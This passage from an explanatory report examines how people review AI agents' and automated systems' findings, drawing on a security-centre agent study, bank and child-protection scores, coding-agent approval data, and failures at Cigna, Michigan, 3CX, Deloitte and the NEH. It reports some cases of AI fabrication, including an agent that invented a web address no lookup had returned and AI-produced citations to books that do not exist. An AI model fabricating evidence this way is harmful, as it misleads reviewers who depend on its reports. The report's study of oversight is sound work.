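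Each ticket starts with an alert, such as a university computer contacting a suspicious address. An analyst looks up the address's reputation, searches the logs for the computer, finds out who owns it and writes a closing report. The Companion makes the same lookups and drafts the report in the centre's usual format, with a verdict and a recommended action. All its tools are read-only, so a bad run wastes time but changes nothing in the centre's systems. The analyst can inspect every query and raw response, ask for more work or rewrite the draft.

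The study covers 108 tickets that six analysts ran through the Companion between late April and the end of July 2026. Three of the analysts handled 100 of the tickets. Most runs used a small language model on the centre's own hardware, and a stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes.

### What screenshots changed

At first the Companion reported its lookups as text. The text was correct, but analysts did not want to rely on it, and one insisted on repeating the lookups by hand. In the first four weeks they used the agent on only three tickets.

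On 28 May the researchers added screenshots. Whenever the agent looked something up, a separate program opened the same page in a browser and saved a picture for the report. By the end of July, analysts had used the Companion on another 105 tickets and kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of those reports. Over the last four weeks the researchers tracked, analysts used the Companion on 47.9% of the centre's tickets.

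Banstola and colleagues attribute the change to how easily analysts could check the evidence. A language model can invent the result of a lookup, but this one handled only text and could not produce a screenshot of a web page. Analysts also put screenshots in their own reports, so the draft now contained what they would have filed anyway.

A screenshot can also reveal a bad search. One analyst pointed out that a screenshot showed no results because the agent had searched only one type of log. A screenshot of the empty refund search in the Harlow case could similarly help the accounts-payable manager if she knew that returned payments appear elsewhere.

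Three early tickets are too few for a proper comparison, and analysts could also edit the agent's standing instructions, including the order of its lookups, when it should abandon a line of inquiry and how it laid out the report. They wrote their own instructions for 55 of the 108 tickets. On those, the median similarity between the draft and the final report was 98.2%, compared with 69.8% under the original instructions. When the researchers changed only the layout, similarity was 94.2%. Much of the increase in acceptance may therefore have come from reports that analysts liked better, without any improvement in the investigations.

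### Analysts kept the text and dropped the action

Analysts reused some or all of the draft's text in 98 of the 108 closing reports (91%). They agreed with the agent's verdict on 72 tickets (67%) and followed its recommendation on 74 (69%). On 38 of those 74, however, the agent had judged the alert harmless and recommended no action.

| The agent's verdict | Tickets | Analyst dropped the recommended action |
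|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 38 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 24 |
| Malicious | 30 | 10 |

On the other 70 tickets, analysts dropped the recommended action almost half the time. They usually kept the agent's account of the evidence and deleted the final sentences. In two cases they did so because someone had already taken the action.

Local knowledge explains many of the disagreements. Analysts closed 26 of the 40 uncertain alerts as harmless, and 15 of those concerned the same kind of web tunnel. Attackers use such tunnels to control infected machines, but students also set them up for their own projects. The analysts knew that tunnels were common on a campus, but the Companion had no tool for finding this out.

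This knowledge is probably right most of the time, but an analyst who relies on it could dismiss the one tunnel that belongs to an attacker. Analysts reached a more serious verdict than the agent on only two tickets and never added an action it had not recommended, so nearly all their changes reduced follow-up work. Nobody checked afterwards whether the closures were right.

The analysts caught some clear errors. In one draft, the Companion listed a suspicious web address that no lookup had returned. The address looked like any other result, and the analyst learned it was invented only by asking where it had come from. In another, the agent reported malware on a computer because the alert's background notes mentioned that malware as an example. There is no way to tell from the study how many errors the analysts accepted.

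### Why reuse doesn't show that the agent was right

Analysts read the agent's draft before they decided. If a persuasive draft led an analyst to close a real attack as harmless, the ticket would still count as a successful reuse. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that the analysts were not independent judges of accuracy, and suggest hiring others to redo some tickets. Analysts also chose which tickets to give the agent and may have picked ones they expected it to handle well.

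The similarity score is a rough measure. A report written from scratch scored about 50%, because both texts named the same machines and addresses. When analysts deleted the recommended action, the median score was still 94.2%.

The evidence on time saved has a similar weakness. Of the three heaviest users, one said the agent saved half their time, another said about 40%, and the third said ten minutes a ticket. Banstola and colleagues used these statements and the ticket times to estimate a saving of 30% to 50%. The centre has no record of when analysts start work on a ticket without the agent, so the comparison relies on the analysts' own estimates.

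| Analyst | Estimated time by hand | Median time with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| A2 | 10 to 20 minutes | 9.9 minutes |
| A3 | About 15 minutes, up to an hour for a new type | 7.6 minutes |
| A5 | 8 minutes if routine, 20 to 30 if complex | 20.6 minutes |

The times with the agent include its own running time and any interruptions, so the analysts spent less time than that checking its work. For A2 and A3, at least, this counts against the argument that checking an agent's work takes as long as doing it. The evidence would be stronger if the study had also shown how thoroughly the analysts checked.

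The Companion was an unofficial research system that analysts used at their own risk, and Banstola and colleagues expect this made the analysts cautious. Near the end, analyst A2 told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." Most of the centre's analysts are students who learn the job there over a year or two, so later recruits might never learn to investigate without the Companion.

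### What 89% confirmed means at OCBC

A money mule is someone whose bank account criminals use to pass on stolen money. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, describe how OCBC, the Singapore bank where they work, looks for mules among its customers. Each week a conventional statistical model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases, and analysts investigate about 100 of them. For each alert, software picks out the ten details that most affected the score, and a language model turns them into a short narrative of red flags. The language model doesn't search for evidence itself, so the system is simpler than the Companion, but its reviewers are in a similar position.

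In December 2025 analysts confirmed 89% of the alerts as mules, compared with 61% under the bank's older system of fixed rules. Alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month, which implies that confirmed mules roughly doubled, from about 129 to 269 a month. The totals are approximate, since 100 cases a week would come to about 400 over the four weeks.

"Confirmed" means an analyst who had the model's narrative agreed with the alert. The older system's 61% also depends on analysts' judgement, but they had no such narrative. The increase could therefore come from better alerts, more persuasive ones, or both.

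Persuasion probably doesn't explain the whole rise in the confirmation rate from 61% to 89%. If 61% of the new alerts were real mules, as before, and analysts confirmed all of them, they would also have had to confirm 28 of the 39 innocent customers in every 100 alerts, or 72%, to reach 89%. Some participants in the experiments on general-knowledge questions accepted wrong answers that often, but trained investigators with access to account records should do better. The new alerts are therefore probably more accurate than the old ones, but OCBC's figures aren't enough to work out by how much.

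The bank also feeds confirmed cases back into the model's training. If analysts wrongly confirm cases involving a certain type of customer, the model may learn to flag more of those customers, and further confirmations will make it look accurate. Police seizure orders, which supply some of the training labels, don't depend on the narratives and should limit this effect.

In tests on past data, the model caught 81.6% of the money mules among the cases that analysts had reviewed. The bank can't tell from this figure how many mules are among the thousands of customers whom nobody investigates each week.

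Zhang and colleagues also tested narratives that three language models wrote about 20 alerts. The model they chose averaged 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy. The most common errors across the three models included overstating how much a detail had affected the alert's score, occasionally tenfold. All 20 alerts concerned confirmed money mules, so the test can't show how convincing a narrative about an innocent customer would be.

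Analysts said the narratives helped them judge quickly whether an alert was plausible. OCBC could test whether the narratives also sway their verdicts by withholding the score and narrative from a random sample of alerts and comparing how often analysts confirm alerts with and without them.

### Faulty scores in child protection

Child-protection agencies have used risk scores for longer, and two studies of them include an outside check on the reviewers' decisions, which OCBC's figures lack.

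In 2016 Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave its hotline workers a score from 1 to 20 for each report of possible child abuse or neglect. If the estimated risk was high enough, the system marked the case as a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to turn it down. A technical fault then made some scores incorrect. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to study what workers did with incorrect scores.

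Hotline workers investigated 66% of all cases marked mandatory and 57% of those marked mandatory by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. After visiting the families, social workers opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second, which suggests that the hotline workers had recognised real risks.

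The workers had heard the call and could still find the correct information in the county's records. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. The score came without an explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues think an explanation could have either revealed the fault or discouraged workers from looking at the records.

These results are old and come from a simple score. Many of the faulty scores were also close to the correct ones. The 57% means that workers still investigated most of the wrongly marked cases, though they may have had other reasons to do so. The study still supports giving the accounts-payable manager access to the bank statement.

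*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar score in another US county, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five workers decided which families to investigate, and for a random share of reports they could also consult the score. Children in those reports had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group, although the teams investigated the same share of families overall.

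Hospital records don't depend on what a worker thought of the score, so this result is much stronger evidence of better decisions than a confirmation rate. The teams investigated no more of the high-scoring children than before, so they weren't simply following the score. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score drew their attention to family circumstances it didn't capture. However, these teams discussed each case as a group, so the benefit may not carry over to a manager working through a queue alone.

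### Approval rates and approval fatigue

Most published data on everyday approvals come from coding agents, which ask the user's permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent submits.

Anthropic suggests that many users click through the prompts by reflex. The 97% figure alone can't establish this, because most commands are harmless. Users may also reject a plan without finding a mistake in it, because they want something different.

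A test with planted commands is more informative. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study through a research vendor and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% when the command came early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is consistent with *approval fatigue*, in which people check less carefully as requests accumulate. However, the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful.

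Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused only six of the 116 it missed, so having them review every command the check let through would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The comparison does not include how often the check blocks harmless commands.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm the user had not asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

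Many users respond to frequent approval prompts by turning them off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an earlier Anthropic study, in which new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so some of them had moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed.

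*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents and files, and found that the user's review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the agent had acted under automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had given the user too little information. For example, a prompt to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. People who report problems aren't a representative sample, so these counts can't be used to estimate how often review fails.

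In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when short of time. If approvals rise as staff get used to an agent, a company therefore can't assume that the staff have good reason to trust it.

Sending fewer prompts may not be enough. In Yan's experiment, people who had set rules in advance got 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but approved a larger share of the out-of-scope actions they saw.

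Coding prompts interrupt programmers who want to do other work, whereas reviewing findings is part of the accounts-payable manager's job. The university analysts, who reviewed one complete report at a time, rejected about half of the proposed actions. A manager who gets dozens of one-line requests a day to hold or release payments would be in a position more like the programmers'.

### Accountants and uncertain entries

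Choi and Xie studied bookkeeping software at 79 small and midsize firms, using hundreds of thousands of transaction entries. The software suggests how to classify each transaction and gives a confidence score. According to *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff* (Murray, 2025), senior accountants tend to step in when the confidence drops, while junior staff are more likely to accept entries that the software has marked as uncertain. CFO Dive quotes the researchers as saying that less experienced accountants may also use the suggestions too little.

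MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports that firms using generative AI finished their monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner and kept ledgers that were 12% more detailed. Neither figure measures accuracy, since an accountant can quickly put a payment in a detailed but wrong category. The firms and accountants that adopted the software may also have already differed from those that did not.

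The difference between senior and junior staff is a good reason to send an agent's least certain findings to experienced reviewers, though doing so would somewhat weaken the juniors' training.

### How an organisation can measure its own review

*VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that a company has to test along with the rest of the system. A company can test its approval step for risk findings in several ways.

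The company plants findings that it knows to be false and counts how many the reviewers accept, with a safeguard to prevent any action on them. It should spread these findings through the working day, because Anthropic's testers did much worse late in a session. It should also include correct findings with known outcomes, or the test will reward reviewers who reject everything.

Even 50 planted errors give only a rough estimate of the share of errors reviewers catch. If they catch 35, the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 81%. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, as in the Microsoft trial of phishing verdicts, and they cover only mistakes that somebody at the company has thought of.

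The system can log the override rate, which is how often reviewers reject or change what the agent proposes. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed way of recording work shared between people and agents, separates edits that keep the agent's decision from edits that replace it. In the university's records, this would distinguish an analyst who shortened a report from one who dropped its recommended action.

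An override rate doesn't show whether the overrides were right. In the invented month of payments, reviewers who spent one minute on each finding accepted about 140 of the 279, including all 80 real duplicates. A reviewer who tossed a coin would accept about as many but reject about 40 of the real duplicates. The rate is more useful as a warning when it changes suddenly while the agent and the cases stay the same.

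Very short review times are the most informative. A manager who approves a hold after four seconds can't have read two invoices and a bank statement. Long times are harder to interpret because the clock keeps running when the reviewer does something else. Times at the university ranged from 2.2 minutes to about five days. Short times can also be a sign of skill. If the company sets a minimum time, reviewers can wait it out before they click.

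A log of the source records a reviewer opened can show that she never looked at the evidence, but not that she understood what she opened. It also omits evidence reviewers can see without clicking, such as the Companion's screenshots. The company should also log how often reviewers open records the agent did not cite, such as the bank statement in the Harlow case, because this is a better sign that they are looking for what the agent missed.

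**Samples of unflagged cases.** The other four measures cover only what reaches the reviewer, so someone also has to examine a sample of the cases the agent did not flag.

Checking for missed cases takes a lot of work when problems are rare. If OCBC investigated 300 randomly chosen customers below its cut-off and found no mules, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such customers were mules. But 1% of 25,000 customers is 250 people, and the 300 investigations would take the team three weeks. The bank could sample more heavily just below the cut-off, where mules are probably more common, and take a smaller random sample from the rest. Even then, it would miss mules whose records look normal to an investigator.

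The company also needs a way to check which decisions were right. A second reviewer could redo a sample of closed findings without seeing the first decision or the agent's rationale, though the same incomplete records could mislead both reviewers. Duplicate payments are easier to check. The company can request supplier account statements for both the findings its manager accepted and those she rejected, then compare the statements with her decisions. Harlow's statement would show one payment for invoice HP-2081.

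## Case reports of review that failed

Few organisations publish measurements of their own reviewers. Outsiders usually learn what a reviewer saw and did only after something has gone wrong and a court, an auditor or a journalist has obtained the records. These records can show how a review failed, but not how often reviews fail, because a reviewer who rejects a false finding causes no lawsuit and outsiders don't hear of the success.

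The best-documented cases involve older software or chatbots. The only one with AI agents, from 2026, rests on disputed allegations.

### Denials that doctors signed in batches

The US health insurer Cigna checks some claims with a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software compares the code for a test with the code for the patient's diagnosis. If Cigna's policy covers the test for that diagnosis, Cigna pays automatically. Otherwise, one of its doctors decides whether to deny the claim as not medically necessary.

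*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica, 2023) reports, from internal records, that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total, enough time to spend two minutes each on only 1% of the claims. Former employees said the doctors signed denials in batches without opening patient files, and one former doctor said that 50 denials took ten seconds. The records don't show how many of the denials were wrong.

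One denial was for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside doctor then read his medical record and found the test justified. Cigna paid more than seven months after the test.

The software reported only that two codes did not match. That finding was presumably correct, since anyone could check it in seconds. But judging whether the test was medically necessary required the patient's file.

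Cigna disputes much of the reporting. The Cigna Group's *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* describes PxDx as simple sorting, without algorithms or AI, for about 50 low-cost procedures. Cigna says it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx, and that physicians can appeal a denied claim or resubmit it with an updated diagnosis code. In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna's lawyers called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gave no alternative figure. They wrote that doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim".

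The 94% figure doesn't help us judge the doctors' review, because the doctors see only the other 6%. The lawyers' list also leaves out the patient's medical record, so the two sides may agree that doctors did not read the record.

Cost helps explain why Cigna reviewed claims this way. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna used to pay many small claims without review. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to PxDx in 2014, it estimated that the change would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. An ordinary review would have cost more than that, so the denials saved money only if doctors spent very little time on them.

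The doctors also had little reason to slow down. They received monthly scorecards of how many PxDx cases they had cleared, and Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so few mistaken denials would be challenged. Cigna says its doctors have no incentive to deny claims and that the savings go to its clients.

Patients sued Cigna in 2023. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), a federal court in California let part of the case continue. The judge wrote that at 1.2 seconds per claim a doctor "allegedly cannot even provide oversight for the algorithm". At that stage a court must assume the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so this is not a finding about what Cigna's doctors did. The judge also accepted Cigna's evidence that PxDx had not handled the claims of three of the six plaintiffs.

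A fourth plaintiff left the case in August 2026, leaving two, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Later that month, the two sides proposed a schedule for arguing until March 2027 about whether the case can continue as a class action (*Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines*, 2026). An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027. When the two sides filed the proposal, no court had decided whether the doctors' reviews were adequate.

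### Fraud findings that staff checked years later

Michigan's unemployment agency did much of its review of a computer system's findings after people had been harmed. The system, called MiDAS, decided whether people who had received benefits had committed fraud. According to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016), the state fined innocent people tens of thousands of dollars. The agency did not say until autumn 2015 that employees would start double-checking the system's findings. A state audit in April 2016 found that the agency also needed to better explain to people why it was accusing them.

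Michigan Public (2016) reported that the state found a 93% error rate when it went back over old cases. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency reported that it was re-examining about 28,000 fraud cases from 2013 to 2015 and had reversed about 47.5% of those it had reviewed so far that year. The two figures cover different batches of cases. If the 47.5% rate held for all 28,000, about 13,300 findings were wrong.

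The reversals suggest that employees could have caught many of these errors at the time. But the later reviewers knew the system was under suspicion, and they may have had explanations from claimants that the agency lacked when it first decided. They also worked for the agency that made the accusations, so they may have been reluctant to reverse some of them.

Wrong accusations could also bring in money. Michigan Public reported that the state's fund for penalties and interest from people accused of fraud had grown from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. Legislators had just taken $10 million from it to help balance the state budget. The state therefore had no financial reason to look for its own mistakes, though this doesn't prove that money influenced any decision. In *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023), the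 agency announced plans to replace its old technology.

### A correct alarm that people took for a false one

Reviewers can also fail by rejecting a correct finding. In March 2023, attackers got malicious code into the desktop app of 3CX, whose internet phone software had more than 600,000 customers. Techdirt's *3CX Knew Its App Was Being Flagged By AV Platforms* (2023) reports that SentinelOne's security software began flagging the app on 22 March because of how it behaved on customers' computers. Customers asked on 3CX's forum whether the alerts were false positives.

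Dissent (2023), in *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious*, relays an Ars Technica report that 3CX's support team then took no action for a week. Nick Galea, the chief executive, denied that the company had ignored the alerts. He explained, as quoted in Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023), that 3CX had checked the app on VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many antivirus programs, and that it had found nothing wrong. A second check a few days later gave the same result. 3CX understood the extent of the attack only when another security firm, CrowdStrike, supplied the details.

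3CX had a correct finding and several days to examine it, but it chose a poor test. SentinelOne's alert was about what the app did when it ran, whereas antivirus scans mostly look for malware that somebody has already identified. Repeating the scan added little, just as rerunning the Harlow agent's queries would only return the same pair of payments. 3CX could have asked SentinelOne what the app had done, or run the app on an isolated computer and watched what it did.

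Earlier false alarms made the mistake easier to make. Galea said such alerts were "not unusual for VoIP apps" (internet calling programs). According to the security company Fortinet, many customers also assumed the alerts were false and told their security software to ignore the app, which would have hidden later warnings too.

Ullrich points out in *Comment* that Microsoft's security software wrongly flagged many links to Zoom, the video-call service, that same week. A security team that believed every alert would have blocked harmless meetings. 3CX's decision may therefore have looked less careless at the time than it does in hindsight, although a company has more reason than its customers to investigate an alert about its own product.

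### False references in an assurance report

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired Deloitte to check the system that enforces the obligations of people on welfare payments. Deloitte's final report was dated 4 July 2025. On 22 August a journalist told the department that an academic had found serious errors in the references. The report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that do not exist, one of them on five pages. It also gave a real article on welfare the wrong title and, according to the journalist, cited it to support advice on software design.

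Deloitte (2025) told Australia's finance department in a letter on 2 September that its staff had used ChatGPT and an in-house AI tool to complete and format the citations at the end of the project. They had given the tools a complete list of sources, and their training had covered checking AI output against source materials. Deloitte wrote that a review had corrected some errors but missed others.

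These errors were among the easiest to catch. Staff could have compared each footnote with the source list they already had, or looked up the books in a library catalogue. Deloitte did not disclose how long the review took or who did it, so it's unclear whether the reviewers were short of time or didn't open the sources.

Deloitte was more critical of itself six weeks later, when its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, accepted in a letter of apology on 14 October that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Both letters could be accurate if somebody reviewed the citations but not in the way the firm's rules required. A client who had seen only the first letter might have concluded that a sound process had let a few errors through.

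The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents released under FOI* (2025) include its demand that Deloitte repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11. The department complained that Deloitte had apologised for the errors without revealing that AI had caused them. Deloitte's chief risk officer then directed a new review, and the firm also corrected errors in the report's summary of a court case. Deloitte maintains that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations. According to the department's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* page, a further corrected version replaced the corrected report on 3 February 2026, so the new review apparently missed some errors even though known errors had prompted it.

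### Grants cancelled after a chatbot's yes or no

In 2026 a US court decided a case about the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research and culture. The court relied on emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony, which are much stronger evidence than allegations. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had searched the agency's grants for links to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).

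A member of the DOGE team testified that he had sent each grant to ChatGPT and asked whether it related "at all to DEI", according to Reader Supported News' *The DOGE-ing of the Humanities Is Being Reversed*. The answer had to begin with yes or no and be under 120 characters. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* reports that the agency's acting chair relied on information from subordinates when cancelling about 1,400 grants worth more than $100 million.

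The agency had taken much more care when it awarded grants. According to the plaintiffs' *Statement of undisputed material facts* (2026), outside experts, agency staff and an advisory council had all reviewed applications. The agency had previously terminated grants only in limited circumstances, such as when a recipient broke the conditions.

In May 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ruled that the mass termination of humanities grants violated constitutional protections of free speech and equal treatment. It also found that DOGE officials had "exercised decisive authority" over the selection of grants, although no statute gave them that authority. The government had sought a ruling in its favour on the same evidence. Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* reports that the termination notices carried the chair's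 signature and that the judge permanently blocked the government from enforcing them. The court also held that using ChatGPT did not excuse the government's conduct, according to a summary by the law firm Feldesman.

Even a correct "yes" from ChatGPT did not justify cancelling a grant, because a grant can relate to DEI without there being any lawful reason to cancel it. Checking the answers more carefully would therefore not have solved the main problem. The court's ruling also means that the people who made the decisions had no power to make them, and the official who had that power only signed.

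### Agents and the evidence they collect

The case that involves AI agents is that of Delve, a US start-up that helps companies get security certificates. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* describes the company's selling point as AI agents that collect evidence, write reports and monitor compliance gaps. One of Delve's founders said in January 2026 that it had more than 1,000 customers. Outside auditors are supposed to examine the evidence before confirming that a company meets a standard.

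In *Delve*, an anonymous critic called deepdelver alleges that the company Delve faked evidence and wrote the auditors' conclusions, and that the auditors then rubber-stamped the reports. Delve denies this. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), Delve says that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence was standard templates.

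The dispute does not establish that any agent made a mistake or that any auditor failed to check an agent's work. But it raises a problem that the older cases did not have. If an agent both collects the evidence and writes it up, a reviewer may open every record and still see only what the agent produced. Cigna's doctors, by contrast, could in principle have opened a patient file that PxDx had not written.

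Agents' mistakes may also be harder to trace. PxDx applied a fixed list, so an investigator who found one bad rule could look for every claim it affected. An agent chooses its own searches and may go wrong in a different way each time. The older cases' lessons about reviewers' time and incentives therefore probably apply to agents better than their lessons about errors.

### Comparing the causes

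| Possible cause | Clearest example | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer did not see the data | Cigna's doctors did not open patient files | Former employees' accounts; Cigna denies that doctors rejected claims without examining them |
| The reviewer had no time | 1.2 seconds per denial at Cigna | Internal records seen by journalists; Cigna calls the figure inaccurate |
| The reviewer could not refuse | DOGE officials controlled the decisions on NEH grants | A court ruling that others held the decisive power, which is not quite the same as proof that the chair could not refuse |
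| Approving a wrong finding cost the reviewer nothing | Cigna expected few appeals; Michigan's penalty fund grew | Documents and press reports establish the incentive but not its effect on decisions |
| Too many false alarms | 3CX dismissed a correct alert | The chief executive's own explanation |
| Several people shared responsibility | NEH's chair relied on subordinates, while DOGE chose the grants | Court ruling and testimony |

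Giving reviewers the source records addresses only the first cause. At Cigna, the causes would have reinforced one another. A doctor could not have read a patient file in 1.2 seconds even if it had been on the screen, and more time would not have removed the scorecard that counted cases. 3CX had the time and authority to investigate, so it needed a better test and a reason to doubt its first answer. Deloitte's staff had the sources, and the firm's letters don't give enough detail to choose among the other explanations.

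Shared responsibility is harder to see from inside an organisation, because each person can point to someone else's check. 3CX relied on VirusTotal, and some of its customers may have relied on 3CX. An approval record listing who checked each document would at least show when nobody had checked one.

In several of these cases an outsider, such as an independent doctor, an academic or a security firm, exposed the error. This is partly because mistakes that staff catch themselves rarely become public. But it also means an organisation hears mainly about mistakes that somebody has a reason to report. Harlow will phone to complain if the accounts-payable manager wrongly holds its money, but it may not notice, or may have little reason to call, if she dismisses a real double payment. A manager who learned only from complaints would gradually become too willing to reject the agent's findings.
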